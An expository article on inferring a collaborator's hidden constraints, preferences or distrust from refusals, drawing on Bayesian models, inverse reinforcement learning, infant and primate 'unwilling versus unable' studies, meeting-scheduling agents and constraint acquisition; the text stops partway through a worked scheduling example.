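# Theory of mind in human-AI collaboration: inferring a partner's constraints from refused actions

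## What a refusal can reveal about a partner

Theory of mind is the attribution of hidden states, such as goals, beliefs and abilities, to another agent in order to explain and predict its actions. People rely on it when they work together, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to give machines some version of it so that they can adapt to the people they work with. Suppose a robot in a storeroom asks a worker to help it carry a heavy box across the room, and she declines. The robot hears the same "no" whatever her reason, but the useful response depends on that reason. If she can't lift her end, the robot could offer a hoist. If she would rather go on unpacking, it could propose another task. If she doubts that it will keep hold of its end, it could demonstrate its grip. If she thinks it means a different box, it could ask more clearly.

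The worker's answer is a refusal, which means any rejection of a proposed or started action, such as saying no, pressing a stop button, pushing the robot's arm away or not turning up at the box. If she cannot lift the weight, or her doctor has forbidden it, she is under a hard constraint, a limit that makes an action impossible or forbidden whatever the reward. If she would rather unpack, she has a preference, or soft constraint, against carrying, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Her capability is what she can carry out. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) defines capability as the probability that an action succeeds when someone attempts it, so a worker who manages such boxes six times out of ten has a capability of 0.6 and no hard constraint. Compliance is her readiness to go along with what the robot proposes or does, and distrust lowers it. Lee and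 colleagues treat trust as a hidden variable that summarizes a person's past interactions with a robot and determines whether she is willing to rely on it. A worker with little trust in the robot might willingly lift the same box with a colleague.

Abilities are easy to leave out of a theory of mind. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) includes capabilities in its definition, alongside beliefs, desires and goals. This matters in practice because, according to Lee and colleagues, a robot that overlooks differences in what people can do may draw wrong conclusions about what they want. If a robot assumes that everybody can lift a box, for example, it can only attribute a worker's refusal to the worker's attitude.

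Research on robots that refuse human orders gives a longer list of reasons. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) set out five conditions for accepting a request: the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can fit it in with its other goals, is obliged to do it by its social role, and would not violate a norm by doing it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) uses the same list and sorts the grounds for non-compliance into objective, normative and practical ones. Most of these reasons also apply to the worker. Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration also involves something like trust, which is not among the five conditions. A small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface refused an order to walk forward, explained that there was no support ahead, and obeyed once the person promised to catch it. The person knew what to change because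 the robot had stated its reason. If a worker says only "no" or "not now", the robot has to infer the reason.

Misunderstanding is a different kind of cause, because the worker turned down something the robot never proposed. Briggs and Scheutz borrow four stages from the psychology of conversation, and a request can fail at any of them: the listener has to be paying attention, perceive the utterance, understand its literal meaning and then understand what the speaker wants. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), which deals with robots that misread people, concludes that the complexity of real tasks makes misunderstandings inevitable. It advises that an unsure robot should ask for explicit confirmation when a mistake would be serious, but may go ahead when the mistake would be minor and the person can interrupt.

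### From a refusal to a belief

Let c stand for a possible cause and r for the refusal. The robot starts with a prior probability P(c) for every cause, and it needs an estimate of P(r | c), the probability that the worker would refuse if c were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(c | r) = P(r | c) × P(c) / Σ P(r | c′) × P(c′)

The sum runs over all the causes c′ on the robot's list. The result is the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its partner's possible hidden states. Since the denominator is the same for every cause, the change in the odds between two causes depends only on the ratio of how likely each makes the refusal. If a refusal is twice as likely under inability as under distrust, it doubles the odds of inability against distrust, and if it is equally likely under both, the odds don't change.

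The probabilities P(r | c) have to come from some assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options exponentially more often but not always. If accepting is worth U(accept) to the worker and refusing is worth U(refuse), then

P(refuse) = exp(β × U(refuse)) / [exp(β × U(accept)) + exp(β × U(refuse))]

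The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this rule, and they justify it as follows. Suppose a person settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best one. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the noisily rational one has the greatest entropy, meaning it makes the fewest further assumptions about her.

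Some evidence suggests that people reason about others in roughly this way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants an animated student looking for lunch among food trucks. In one scene, the student can see a Korean truck but walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, but participants inferred from what he passed over that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A model that applied Bayes' rule to a noisily rational student closely matched the average judgements across 73 scenes, with correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the penalty for walking from the model, the correlations fell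 to 0.75 and 0.10. However, they fitted β to the participants' answers, and the participants were onlookers watching a triangle on a map, which is quite different from having a partner turn down one's own proposal.

### A limit and a dislike

Hard constraints and preferences enter the choice rule at different places. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent a hard constraint by removing actions from those available. In their example, a general model of cars is adapted to a particular car on a particular road. The engine limits the car's acceleration to 4 metres per second squared, and the law limits its speed to 100 kilometres per hour. Any course of action that breaks either the physical or the legal limit gets probability zero. In the worker's case, removing "accept" leaves refusing as the only option, so she refuses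 with probability 1, whatever the value of carrying the box.

A preference leaves both options available but lowers the value of one. If β is 1 and refusing is worth 0 points, a worker with no objection, for whom carrying is worth 2.2 points, refuses about one time in ten. If she dislikes carrying enough to lower its value by 3.6 points, to −1.4, she refuses about eight times in ten. Distrust has the same effect, but only on jobs that involve the robot.

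At ordinary stakes, a single refusal is consistent with both a worker who can't lift the box and one who doesn't want to, since the first nearly always refuses and the second usually does. Raising the reward helps the robot distinguish them. A bonus of 3 points lowers the reluctant worker's refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.17, and a bonus of 5 lowers it to about 0.03, while the worker who can't lift the box keeps refusing.

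Whether to model a limit as absolute is partly a technical choice. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that hard constraints are a poor fit for settings with an element of chance, because an agent can rarely reduce the probability of breaking a limit to zero. Some methods instead treat a constraint as a negative reward, and *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) uses penalties that vary across actions, positions and features of the environment. The drawback is that a very large penalty and a true impossibility produce the same behaviour at every stake the robot has tried.

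Five- and six-year-olds seem to understand that a partner's refusal says more about ability when the reward is one the partner really wants. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, describe a person's utility as reward minus cost, and observe that one choice reveals only how the two compare. In one of their experiments, children learned that a puppet, Cookie Monster, liked cookies better than crackers (other children got a puppet with a favourite plant), and that nobody knew whether the puppet could climb a tall box. The experimenter asked where to put the two items to find out. Fourteen of 16 children put the favourite on the tall box, where the puppet's leaving it behind would suggest that it couldn't climb. In another experiment, two puppets each took a cracker from the short box while a cookie sat on the tall one. Children knew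 that Cookie Monster loved cookies and that the other puppet liked both treats equally. Asked which puppet could not climb, 12 of 16 picked Cookie Monster. An abstract in Psychological Science reports that children also draw moral conclusions from such differences, inferring that the less competent of two agents who refuse to help is nicer.

A storeroom robot cannot always use the children's test to learn why a worker refuses to lift a box. A bonus large enough to reveal the reason may tempt a worker with a bad back to try the lift, and a distrustful worker becomes more nervous about the robot dropping the box if it is more valuable.

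### Refusing as choosing

Jeon and colleagues extend this beyond spoken answers with an idea called reward-rational choice. They propose that a robot can interpret almost any human feedback as a choice that is approximately best for the person's true reward, given the options she had. To do this, the robot needs the set of options and a "grounding function", which maps each option to a course of action the robot can evaluate.

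Their treatment of the off switch is an example. A person can press the switch or do nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the path the robot was about to follow, while pressing the switch grounds to the same path up to that moment, followed by standing still. If she presses it, the robot can infer that she probably considered stopping there better than carrying on, even though she hasn't said what she wants. It can then update its estimate of her reward by Bayes' rule. The worker's "no" can be read the same way, since accepting grounds to the two of them carrying the box, and refusing grounds to the box staying put while she unpacks.

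Nobody observes the option set, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can make the inference worse. The worker's failure to suggest a hoist is evidence against weight being the problem only if she knew there was a hoist. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the form of the feedback is itself a choice, so someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged its arm has indicated that a nudge would not be enough.

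The original method infers only rewards and is built on the assumption that the person could have chosen any option in the set. That assumption may be false here, because she may be unable to lift the box. A robot that treats "accept" as definitely available to her will mistake an inability for a dislike. To avoid this, it has to represent uncertainty about her options as well as her reward, and include "cannot lift" as a separate possible cause of the refusal.

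### The box in numbers

Suppose the robot considers four possibilities, with invented but reasonable figures. Most workers have no particular obstacle, so that possibility gets a prior of 0.70. "Cannot lift", "prefers other work" and "distrusts the robot" get 0.10 each. A worker with no obstacle refuses with probability 0.10, because people are sometimes tired or busy. A worker who prefers other work or distrusts the robot refuses with probability 0.80. A worker who cannot lift the box refuses with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because some people overestimate their strength and agree.

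When she refuses, the robot multiplies each prior by the probability of refusal, which gives 0.070 for no obstacle, 0.095 for cannot lift, and 0.080 each for preferring other work and distrusting the robot. Dividing by their sum, 0.325, gives beliefs of about 0.22, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.25. The robot has learned that something is probably wrong, since the combined probability of the three obstacles has risen from 0.30 to 0.78, but it has learned almost nothing about which obstacle it is. The entropy over the four possibilities has risen from 1.36 bits to 1.99, close to the maximum of 2.

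Repeating the question would help only a little, so the robot changes the offer. It asks whether she would move the box alone with a hoist while the robot does something else. The hoist removes the problem of weight and the robot's absence removes the problem of distrust, so only a worker who prefers other work should still object. The probability of refusal is now 0.80 if she prefers other work and 0.10 if she has no obstacle, cannot lift the box or distrusts the robot. She accepts. The robot multiplies its beliefs by the corresponding acceptance probabilities (0.20 for prefers other work and 0.90 for the rest) and rescales, which gives about 0.27 for no obstacle, 0.36 for cannot lift, 0.07 for prefers other work and 0.30 for distrusts the robot. A preference for other work is now unlikely. Inability and distrust both remain plausible, and this offer could not distinguish between them because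 it removed both obstacles together.

The robot can distinguish trouble with weight from distrust by making an offer that removes only one of these obstacles. If it proposes carrying a light box together, a worker whose only trouble is weight should agree (refusal probability 0.10), while one who distrusts the robot should still decline (0.80). The refusal probabilities stay at 0.10 for a worker with no obstacle and 0.80 for one who prefers other work. The last two columns of the table give the robot's belief after each answer.

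| Cause | Prior | Heavy box refused | Hoist accepted | Then light box refused | Then light box accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Cannot lift | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Prefers other work | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Distrusts the robot | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

If the worker refuses the light box, that suggests distrust. If she accepts it, inability is about five times as likely as distrust, but there is still a good chance that nothing was stopping her earlier and she refused anyway, as she does one time in ten.

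Jeon and colleagues give a general rule for choosing what to ask a person, which is to pick the question with the largest expected information gain. Applied to the robot's belief after the hoist, the rule favors proposing the heavy box again (0.42 bits) over offering the light box (0.38 bits). The repeat scores higher because it is a good test of whether there was any obstacle, but it does little to identify which one, since inability and distrust would both produce a refusal most of the time. A robot that has to decide between fetching the hoist again and demonstrating its grip needs to know which obstacle it faces, so it should offer the light box.

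The calculation depends on two further assumptions. The first is that her answers are independent given the cause, so a passing bad mood that affects two answers in a row would count twice. The second is that the list includes the true cause. If the true cause is one the list leaves out, such as misunderstanding, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the wrong causes, a fault known as misspecification.

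### When more refusals do not help

If the robot had no hoist and no light box and could only repeat its first proposal, each refusal would multiply the odds of inability against distrust by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Starting from even odds, the robot would need 14 refusals in a row to reach ten to one. The factor between distrust and a preference for other work is exactly 1, so repeated refusals would not change their relative odds. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available observations cannot tell competing explanations apart, however many the robot collects.

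The same problem has a long history in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into a harmless part and a serious part. The harmless part is that behaviour cannot reveal whether rewards come in dollars or cents, which makes no difference to any prediction. The serious part is that substantially different rewards can produce the same behaviour in a given setting. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x in a maze might value only x, or it might also value a square y that lies on a shortest path. Watching it longer in the same maze will not settle the matter, but moving the walls can. In a redesigned maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value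 and roughly how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the settings can recover the rewards to any desired precision, with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the best square was worth 10, even the most accurate estimate from a single maze had an error of more than 5. These results concern simulated agents that act optimally.

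*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the difficulty remains when agents are noisily rational. Even an observer who knows every choice probability exactly cannot determine the rewards from one environment. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined. The worker facing the box is the smallest possible case, with one situation and two actions. Her rate of refusal shows how much better or worse carrying is than not carrying, but not whether carrying is unpleasant or unpacking is a treat. The paper also proves that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different degrees of patience about future rewards, determines the rewards up to a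 constant.

Offering a hoist instead of a heavy box is a small version of changing the environment. But both results assume that the observer already knows what each action does when the agent takes it, and only needs to infer the rewards. The storeroom robot doesn't know whether the worker would succeed in lifting the box. Lee and colleagues' robot learns a person's capability by counting successes and failures, and a refused lift counts as neither.

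The worker may also be thinking about the robot. Çelikok and colleagues distinguish models of a user who plans around a fixed system from those of a user who knows that the system is learning from her. If the worker realises that one refusal will bring out the hoist for the rest of the day, she has a reason to refuse boxes she could manage, and the refusal probabilities in the table no longer describe her behaviour.

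The robot has to weigh how much work an offer would get done against what the worker's answer would reveal. The standard mathematical framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models planning when part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the worker's strength, taste and trust. The robot keeps a belief about these, revises it after each of her answers, and chooses its next action by looking ahead at how the belief and the work might develop. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), the resulting plans automatically balance gathering information against reaching the goal, with no separate rule about when to ask. Most problems of realistic size are too large to solve exactly, so robots use approximations. If the heavy box was the only job that day, the plan ends when the worker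 moves it with the hoist, and the robot never finds out whether she could have lifted it. If there are forty more boxes to move, it is probably worth taking a minute to offer her a light one and see how she answers.

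## Unwilling or unable: how infants, toddlers and chimpanzees read a refusal

Human infants begin to treat an unwilling partner differently from an unable one at about nine months. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) had a woman hand toys to infants aged 6, 9, 12 and 18 months, but some handovers failed. In the unwilling condition, she might tease the infant with the toy or play with it herself. In the unable condition, she tried to give it but couldn't, for example because she accidentally dropped it. The infant got no toy in either condition, so an infant who cared only about the result should have reacted the same way to both.

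The three older groups showed more impatience, such as reaching for the toy or looking away, when the adult was unwilling. Behne and colleagues particularly emphasized the accidents and failed attempts. In those cases the adult did not achieve what she was trying to do, so an infant who judged her only by results would have had no reason to be patient.

The six-month-olds showed no sign of telling unwillingness from inability. They may not have grasped the difference, or babies of that age may have fewer ways of showing impatience. The starting age is also in some doubt, since Marsh and colleagues reported in 2010 that both six- and nine-month-olds told goals apart even when the movements were similar.

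### The same test with chimpanzees

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, had already tested the idea with chimpanzees. An experimenter repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a transparent panel and then, on some trials, failed to. Tomasello (2022), who helped design the experiment, describes it in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. The unwilling experimenter stared at the food without giving it, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it. The researchers matched each of these actions with two unable ones in which the food and the experimenter's gaze moved in much the same way. For example, the two matched with teasing were dropping the food on its way to the chimpanzee, so that it rolled back, and trying to push it through a hole that was too small.

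This matching matters because, judged by movement alone, teasing resembles its two unable counterparts more than it resembles sitting and staring at the food. A chimpanzee that responded to movement should therefore have treated teasing like those unable actions. Instead, the chimpanzees reacted to the unwilling actions with frustration or impatience and to the unable ones with patience. Call and colleagues measured these reactions by what the animals did and how long they stayed. Without any training, they produced more behaviours, such as begging and making noise, and left the testing station earlier when the experimenter was unwilling.

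The chimpanzees might simply have been frustrated at seeing food they could not reach. To test this, Call and colleagues ran a control in which the experimenter put the food down and left, as Canteloup and Meunier (2017) describe in their macaque study, *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*. The chimpanzees did less and went away sooner than when he stayed, which suggests that their begging was meant for him.

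Other teams have since found similar differences in other species. Capuchin monkeys distinguished an unwilling human from an unable one, but not when inanimate rods performed the actions. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments that tracked dogs' movements in three dimensions. The dogs reacted more impatiently to the unwilling human than to the unable one.

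### Motives or movements

These results don't prove that the infants or the animals were thinking about what the adult wanted. A person who teases moves differently from a person who drops things, and a subject could learn which movements usually end with food or a toy. Canteloup and Meunier describe a version of this objection that Povinelli and Vonk proposed in 2003. A monkey might have learned only that food held close to it tends to arrive and food behind a barrier does not. It would then behave as if it knew the experimenter meant well, even if it had no understanding of intentions.

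Povinelli has since made the objection more general. An animal must perceive objects and events before it can infer what someone wants, and Povinelli argues that these perceptions are enough to explain every current result without that inference. If so, researchers also face an identifiability problem, because each new variation of the experiment gives the animal something new to perceive and so cannot show whether it also infers a mental state.

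Canteloup and Meunier tried to rule out the simplest form of the objection by keeping the experimenter's movements the same. They tested 15 Tonkean macaques in six sessions each. The experimenter moved a raisin back and forth between herself and a feeding hole, looking alternately at the raisin and the monkey. In the unwilling condition, the hole was open and she kept the raisin just out of the monkey's grasp. In the unable condition, a shutter covered the hole and her hand hit it. The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14% when she was unable. They also threatened her more when she was unwilling, though threats took up less than 0.5% of the time.

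Canteloup and Meunier conclude that the monkeys were not simply reading her movements. But the shutter was itself a visible difference, and closing it made the raisin hard to grab. The other measures are difficult to interpret too. The macaques begged more from the unable experimenter, about 2.4 times per trial against 1.6 for the unwilling one, whereas the chimpanzees had begged more from the unwilling one. A reasonable explanation is that the monkeys could still put an arm through a lower opening when the shutter was closed, but the prediction is rather loose if understanding can mean more begging in one species and less in another. The macaques also stayed in their seats more than 95% of the time in every condition, so the measure of patience that had worked with chimpanzees was uninformative.

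Tomasello concedes that the experimenter's behaviour differed subtly between conditions in the chimpanzee study and in several related ones. But he points to later experiments by Buttelmann and colleagues, who kept the human's actions during the test identical, changed only the context, and concluded that great apes do infer goals from context. Other experiments had negative results. In a 1998 experiment, chimpanzees did not prefer a person who spilled their juice by accident to one who deliberately poured it on the floor. Tonkean macaques and capuchins failed a 2015 test in which a person marked one box on purpose and another by accident. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the box task was harder because the monkeys had to realise that the person was trying to tell them something.

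There is good evidence that chimpanzees respond to something more general than a particular hand movement, because the unable actions looked so different from one another. But it does not show that they attribute a lasting attitude to the person. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates an intention directed at the future, such as planning to walk the dog tomorrow, from the intention in an action under way, such as walking the dog now. Canteloup and Meunier claim only that their macaques recognize the second kind. An animal with only this ability could see that the experimenter is not trying to hand over the raisin without having any expectation about whether she will be more generous tomorrow.

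### When both agents say no

The adults in these experiments made their refusals fairly easy to interpret. An unable adult usually showed that she was unable, by fumbling or by pushing at a hole that was too small. The storeroom worker who says "no" to a heavy box hasn't touched it, so there is no failed attempt to observe.

In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz studied how toddlers judge two agents who both refuse to help but differ in competence. Toddlers can tell agents apart by how much time and effort each needs to reach a goal, and children generally prefer the one who needs less. The toddlers still preferred the more competent agent after both had refused, but they thought the less competent one was nicer, so they were not just forming a general liking for one agent.

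The explanation is the same comparison of reward and difficulty that children applied to Cookie Monster, except that the reward now includes the satisfaction of helping. If helping was very easy, an agent that refused can hardly have cared about helping at all, but if it was very hard, the agent may have cared a good deal and still refused.

Suppose an agent could value helping at anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, so the average is 5. The agent helps whenever this value exceeds the cost. The table shows what an observer who knows the cost should conclude from each answer.

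| Cost of helping | Chance of refusal | Average value placed on helping, after a refusal | Average value placed on helping, after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 9 |

Refusing lowers the estimated niceness of a competent agent, for whom helping takes 1 unit of effort, from 5 to 0.5, but that of a less competent agent, for whom it takes 8, only to 4. The less competent agent seems nicer because its refusal was weaker evidence against it, though it might be just as selfish. The last column gives the reverse case, in which help that takes a lot of effort is stronger evidence of niceness than help that takes little. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz report that adults judge this way too, praising people who help when it is difficult and blaming those who don't help when it is easy.

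Real agents are less consistent than this, but noisily rational choice gives the same pattern. Suppose one agent values helping at 3 and another at 0, refusing is worth 0 to both, and β is 1. If helping costs 1, the first agent refuses about 12% of the time and the second about 73%, so a refusal makes the odds that the observer is dealing with the indifferent agent about six times higher. If helping costs 8, both refuse more than 99% of the time, so a refusal barely changes the odds.

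This only works if the observer has other evidence of how much effort helping would take, as the children did. A storeroom robot that has often seen the worker carry 10-kilogram boxes with ease can take her refusal to carry another as a sign of reluctance. If she refuses the first 40-kilogram box she is offered, the robot can infer much less about her attitude.

Cost-and-reward reasoning may begin early. Liu (2017) reports that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from the costs it accepts to reach it. Infants in Behne and colleagues' study began to distinguish unwilling adults from unable ones at close to the same age, but an infant could be impatient with a teasing adult without weighing anyone's costs.

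Claims that infants also judge helpful and unhelpful characters are less certain. In experiments that began in 2007, infants of three and six months preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had pushed it down. Woo (2022) reports in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that at least two teams failed to replicate such findings, although a meta-analysis of early social evaluation was more supportive. These experiments tested whom infants prefer, so the failed replications do not bear directly on whether infants can tell unwilling from unable.

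### A partner in a shared game

The infants in Behne and colleagues' study and the chimpanzees in Call and colleagues' study were waiting to be given something. They shared no task with the adult, who needed nothing from them. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argue in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that the crucial difference between human cognition and that of other species is taking part in activities with shared goals. If so, the experiments with toys and food did not test understanding of refusals during shared activities, where people need it most.

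Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, moved the test into a joint activity. They had 24 children aged 27 months play four games with an adult, who stopped partway through her turn and did nothing for 10 seconds. In a game with toy trains, for example, she either knocked her train off the ramp by accident and exclaimed "Oh, whoops!", or deliberately put it on the ground and said "Well, no". The researchers counted how often the child encouraged her to go on, by pointing to her side of the apparatus, handing her the object or asking her to continue.

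Children encouraged her with gestures in 33% of the interruptions when she was unable to continue and 19% when she was unwilling. The figures were 39% and 26% when purely spoken encouragement was included. Six children protested at least once, always when she was unwilling. A second group of 24 children, aged 21 months, had 15 seconds to respond because they moved more slowly. They gestured in 32% of interruptions in the unable condition and 17% in the unwilling condition.

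The result for the younger children is weaker than it looks. Warneken and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and justified this by the first experiment. Under the two-tailed test they had used there, the probability of a difference this large by chance would be about 0.075, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The pattern among individual children is more reassuring, since 13 encouraged the unable partner more, 4 the unwilling one, and 7 encouraged both equally.

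Warneken and colleagues tested whether the children simply wanted their own turn and used the adult as a tool. In two games the child needed her, and in two the child could play alone. In one of the games that needed her, one player had to hold up a cylinder from one side so that the other could take out a toy. If she was only a tool, children should have encouraged her mainly in the games that needed her. They gestured about equally often in both kinds of game, in 25% and 27% of interruptions among the older group.

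The surface-cue objection applies here too, since a dropped train looks different from one that somebody puts down. Warneken and colleagues reply that the cues varied from game to game. In one game, players pressed levers with a sponge to make a rabbit appear, and the conditions differed in who had moved the adult's sponge. In the cylinder game, the unable adult struggled with a stuck object while the unwilling one played with it. No single cue explains all four games, although a child could have learned several. In the rabbit game, a second experimenter took the sponge while the adult was looking at her watch, so a child who pointed to it may have thought that she didn't know where it was, rather than that she was unable to play.

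The children responded to an adult partner's reason for stopping a shared game, but they did not change their own part in the game to suit that reason. They were about as likely to wait for her, carry on alone or wander off when she was unwilling as when she was unable. Their response also could not affect how the game went, because she always resumed her role when the time was up. An experiment on teamwork would have to let the child's interpretation of the refusal affect the result. For example, it could offer a different job that an unable partner could do and test whether the pair then got the toy out sooner.

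## Scheduling agents and constraint learners: when every "no" means a broken rule

Scheduling programs use what they infer from one refusal to choose their next proposal, so unlike the toddlers in Warneken and colleagues' games, they can affect the outcome by working out why a partner refused. Their problem is also easier than the storeroom robot's, because their designers usually assume that every refusal is truthful and means the proposal would break a hard constraint. The probability of refusal is then 1 if the proposal breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so Bayes' rule reduces to ruling out explanations that don't fit the partner's response.

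### Arranging a meeting without showing the calendar

*Constraint-based reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent problem solving* (Wallace and Freuder, 2005) studies software agents that arrange a meeting for people who want to keep their calendars private. One agent proposes a meeting that fits its own schedule, and the others accept or reject it. *Multi-agent meeting scheduling with preferences* (Franzin, Freuder and colleagues) describes a closely related system in more detail. Its agents take turns proposing a one-hour slot between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in one of five American cities, and the others reply only to the proposer. If any agent rejects the proposal, the next agent makes a different one.

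The agents treat scheduling as a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), which means finding a value for every variable without breaking any constraint. Each time slot is a variable, and its value is the city where the person has a meeting. The constraints come from travel, since nobody can attend a meeting in New York at 2 p.m. and another in Los Angeles at 3 p.m. Each agent knows its own calendar and the travel times, but not the other agents' appointments. Wallace and Freuder therefore gave each agent "shadow CSPs", which record possibilities about another agent, such as the meetings it could have and the slots it could attend. The agent deletes possibilities as it learns more.

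Suppose agent A proposes Monday at 2 p.m. in New York. Agent B can infer that A has no meeting at that time, and none elsewhere that would make the trip impossible. If B accepts, A learns the same about B. If B rejects, A learns only that B has a meeting at 2 p.m. in some city or a meeting at another time that is too far from New York. Franzin and colleagues call this inference "very vague" because it doesn't let A rule out any other slot for certain.

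A can learn much more from a rejection by combining it with acceptances. Suppose the only cities are New York and Philadelphia, and meetings in different cities must start at least three hours apart. Six meetings could explain why B rejected 2 p.m. in New York: one in New York at 2 p.m., or one in Philadelphia at noon, 1, 2, 3 or 4 p.m. Later B accepts 1 p.m. in New York, although a third agent turns it down. B therefore has no meeting in Philadelphia between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., which leaves 2 p.m. in New York and 4 p.m. in Philadelphia. If B also accepts 3 p.m. in New York, that rules out 4 p.m. in Philadelphia. A now knows that B has a meeting in New York at 2 p.m., although B never mentioned it.

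Wallace, Freuder and Minca, in *Possibilistic reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent systems*, found that agents can make such discoveries if they remember which answers led to which deductions. Wallace and Freuder also used the deductions to speed up the search when agents could communicate little. They combined the shadow CSPs with arc consistency, a procedure that deletes a value when no remaining value of a neighbouring variable is compatible with it. However, Wallace and colleagues report that the method works best when agents disclose a small amount of real calendar information, such as the meetings that conflict with a proposal.

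### What the agents gave away

Franzin and colleagues simulated three agents with between 5 and 40 existing meetings each and averaged the results over 100 runs. When the agents stopped at the first slot that suited everyone, they revealed the most about their calendars at around 15 existing meetings. They revealed less with emptier calendars because they agreed quickly, and less with fuller ones because they rarely accepted a proposal and most of the information comes from acceptances. When they kept looking for the best slot, agents with few meetings revealed more, because they had many slots to compare. With 25 or more meetings each, the first slot they agreed on was almost as good as the best, so continuing took more time for little benefit.

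In another set of simulations, Brito and Meseguer (2003), in *Distributed Meeting Scheduling*, compared the take-turns protocol with two others by having 12 agents look for one meeting in a week of 40 time slots and three possible places. Under all three protocols, even the least informed agent identified almost 10 free slots in the other agents' calendars, but the agents learned almost nothing for certain about when the others could not meet. However, Brito and Meseguer counted only part of what a rejection can reveal, so their figures may miss deductions like the one about New York.

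Refusals therefore seem to reduce privacy mostly indirectly. A "no" reveals little by itself, but it prolongs the negotiation, and each extra round brings another proposal and perhaps more acceptances.

A protocol can also hide who refused. In one that Brito and Meseguer tested, agents pass a proposal along a chain, and a rejection travels back the same way. If the third of five agents objects, the first knows only that a later agent did. This doesn't protect the last agent, because the fourth knows that only the fifth could have objected. Every agent who receives the proposal also knows that all the earlier ones accepted it.

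In 2004, Silaghi, Rajeshirke and Wallace listed shadow CSPs among the attacks on privacy and developed a cryptographic system in which the participants learn only one randomly chosen solution. The system keeps everything else secret as long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the participants. The same secrecy would stop a well-meaning partner from learning anything useful about the others' constraints.

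### Learning a person's rules

The scheduling agents already have a model of how meetings and travel limit a calendar. In constraint acquisition, a program has to learn the rules by proposing assignments to a user, who answers yes or no. This is useful because many people can recognise a bad timetable but can't write down every rule a good one must satisfy.

Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues (2013), in *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries*, introduced an influential program of this kind called QuAcq. It starts with a list of candidate constraints, known as the bias. To produce the list, the designers choose a few relations, such as "equal" and "different", and apply them to every suitable combination of variables. Five variables and those two relations give 20 candidates, two for each of the ten pairs. QuAcq then works as follows:

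1. It proposes a complete assignment that satisfies every constraint it has learned so far and violates at least one remaining candidate. If no such assignment exists, it has finished.
2. If the user says yes, it deletes every candidate that the proposal violates, because the user would have said no if any of them were true.
3. If the user says no, at least one true constraint forbids the proposal. QuAcq asks about parts of the proposal to find out which variables that constraint involves.
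4. It asks about other values of those variables until it knows which relation holds between them, adds the constraint to what it has learned, and returns to the first step.

The partial questions in the third step were the main innovation. Earlier programs asked only about complete assignments and could need exponentially many questions. Partial questions are slightly harder for the user, who has to judge, for example, whether "Monday" would break a rule before anything else is settled.

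### The upstairs room on Monday

Suppose a program is arranging a training session and has to choose a day, a room, a time of day and a trainer. It has seven candidate rules:

- no sessions on Mondays
- never the upstairs room
- no sessions in the morning
- never upstairs on a Monday
- upstairs only on Fridays
- never upstairs in the morning
- never Ana in the morning

The only actual rule is that nobody can use the upstairs room on a Monday. The program's first proposal violates all seven candidate rules.

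| Proposal | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, upstairs, morning, Ana | No | At least one candidate is true |
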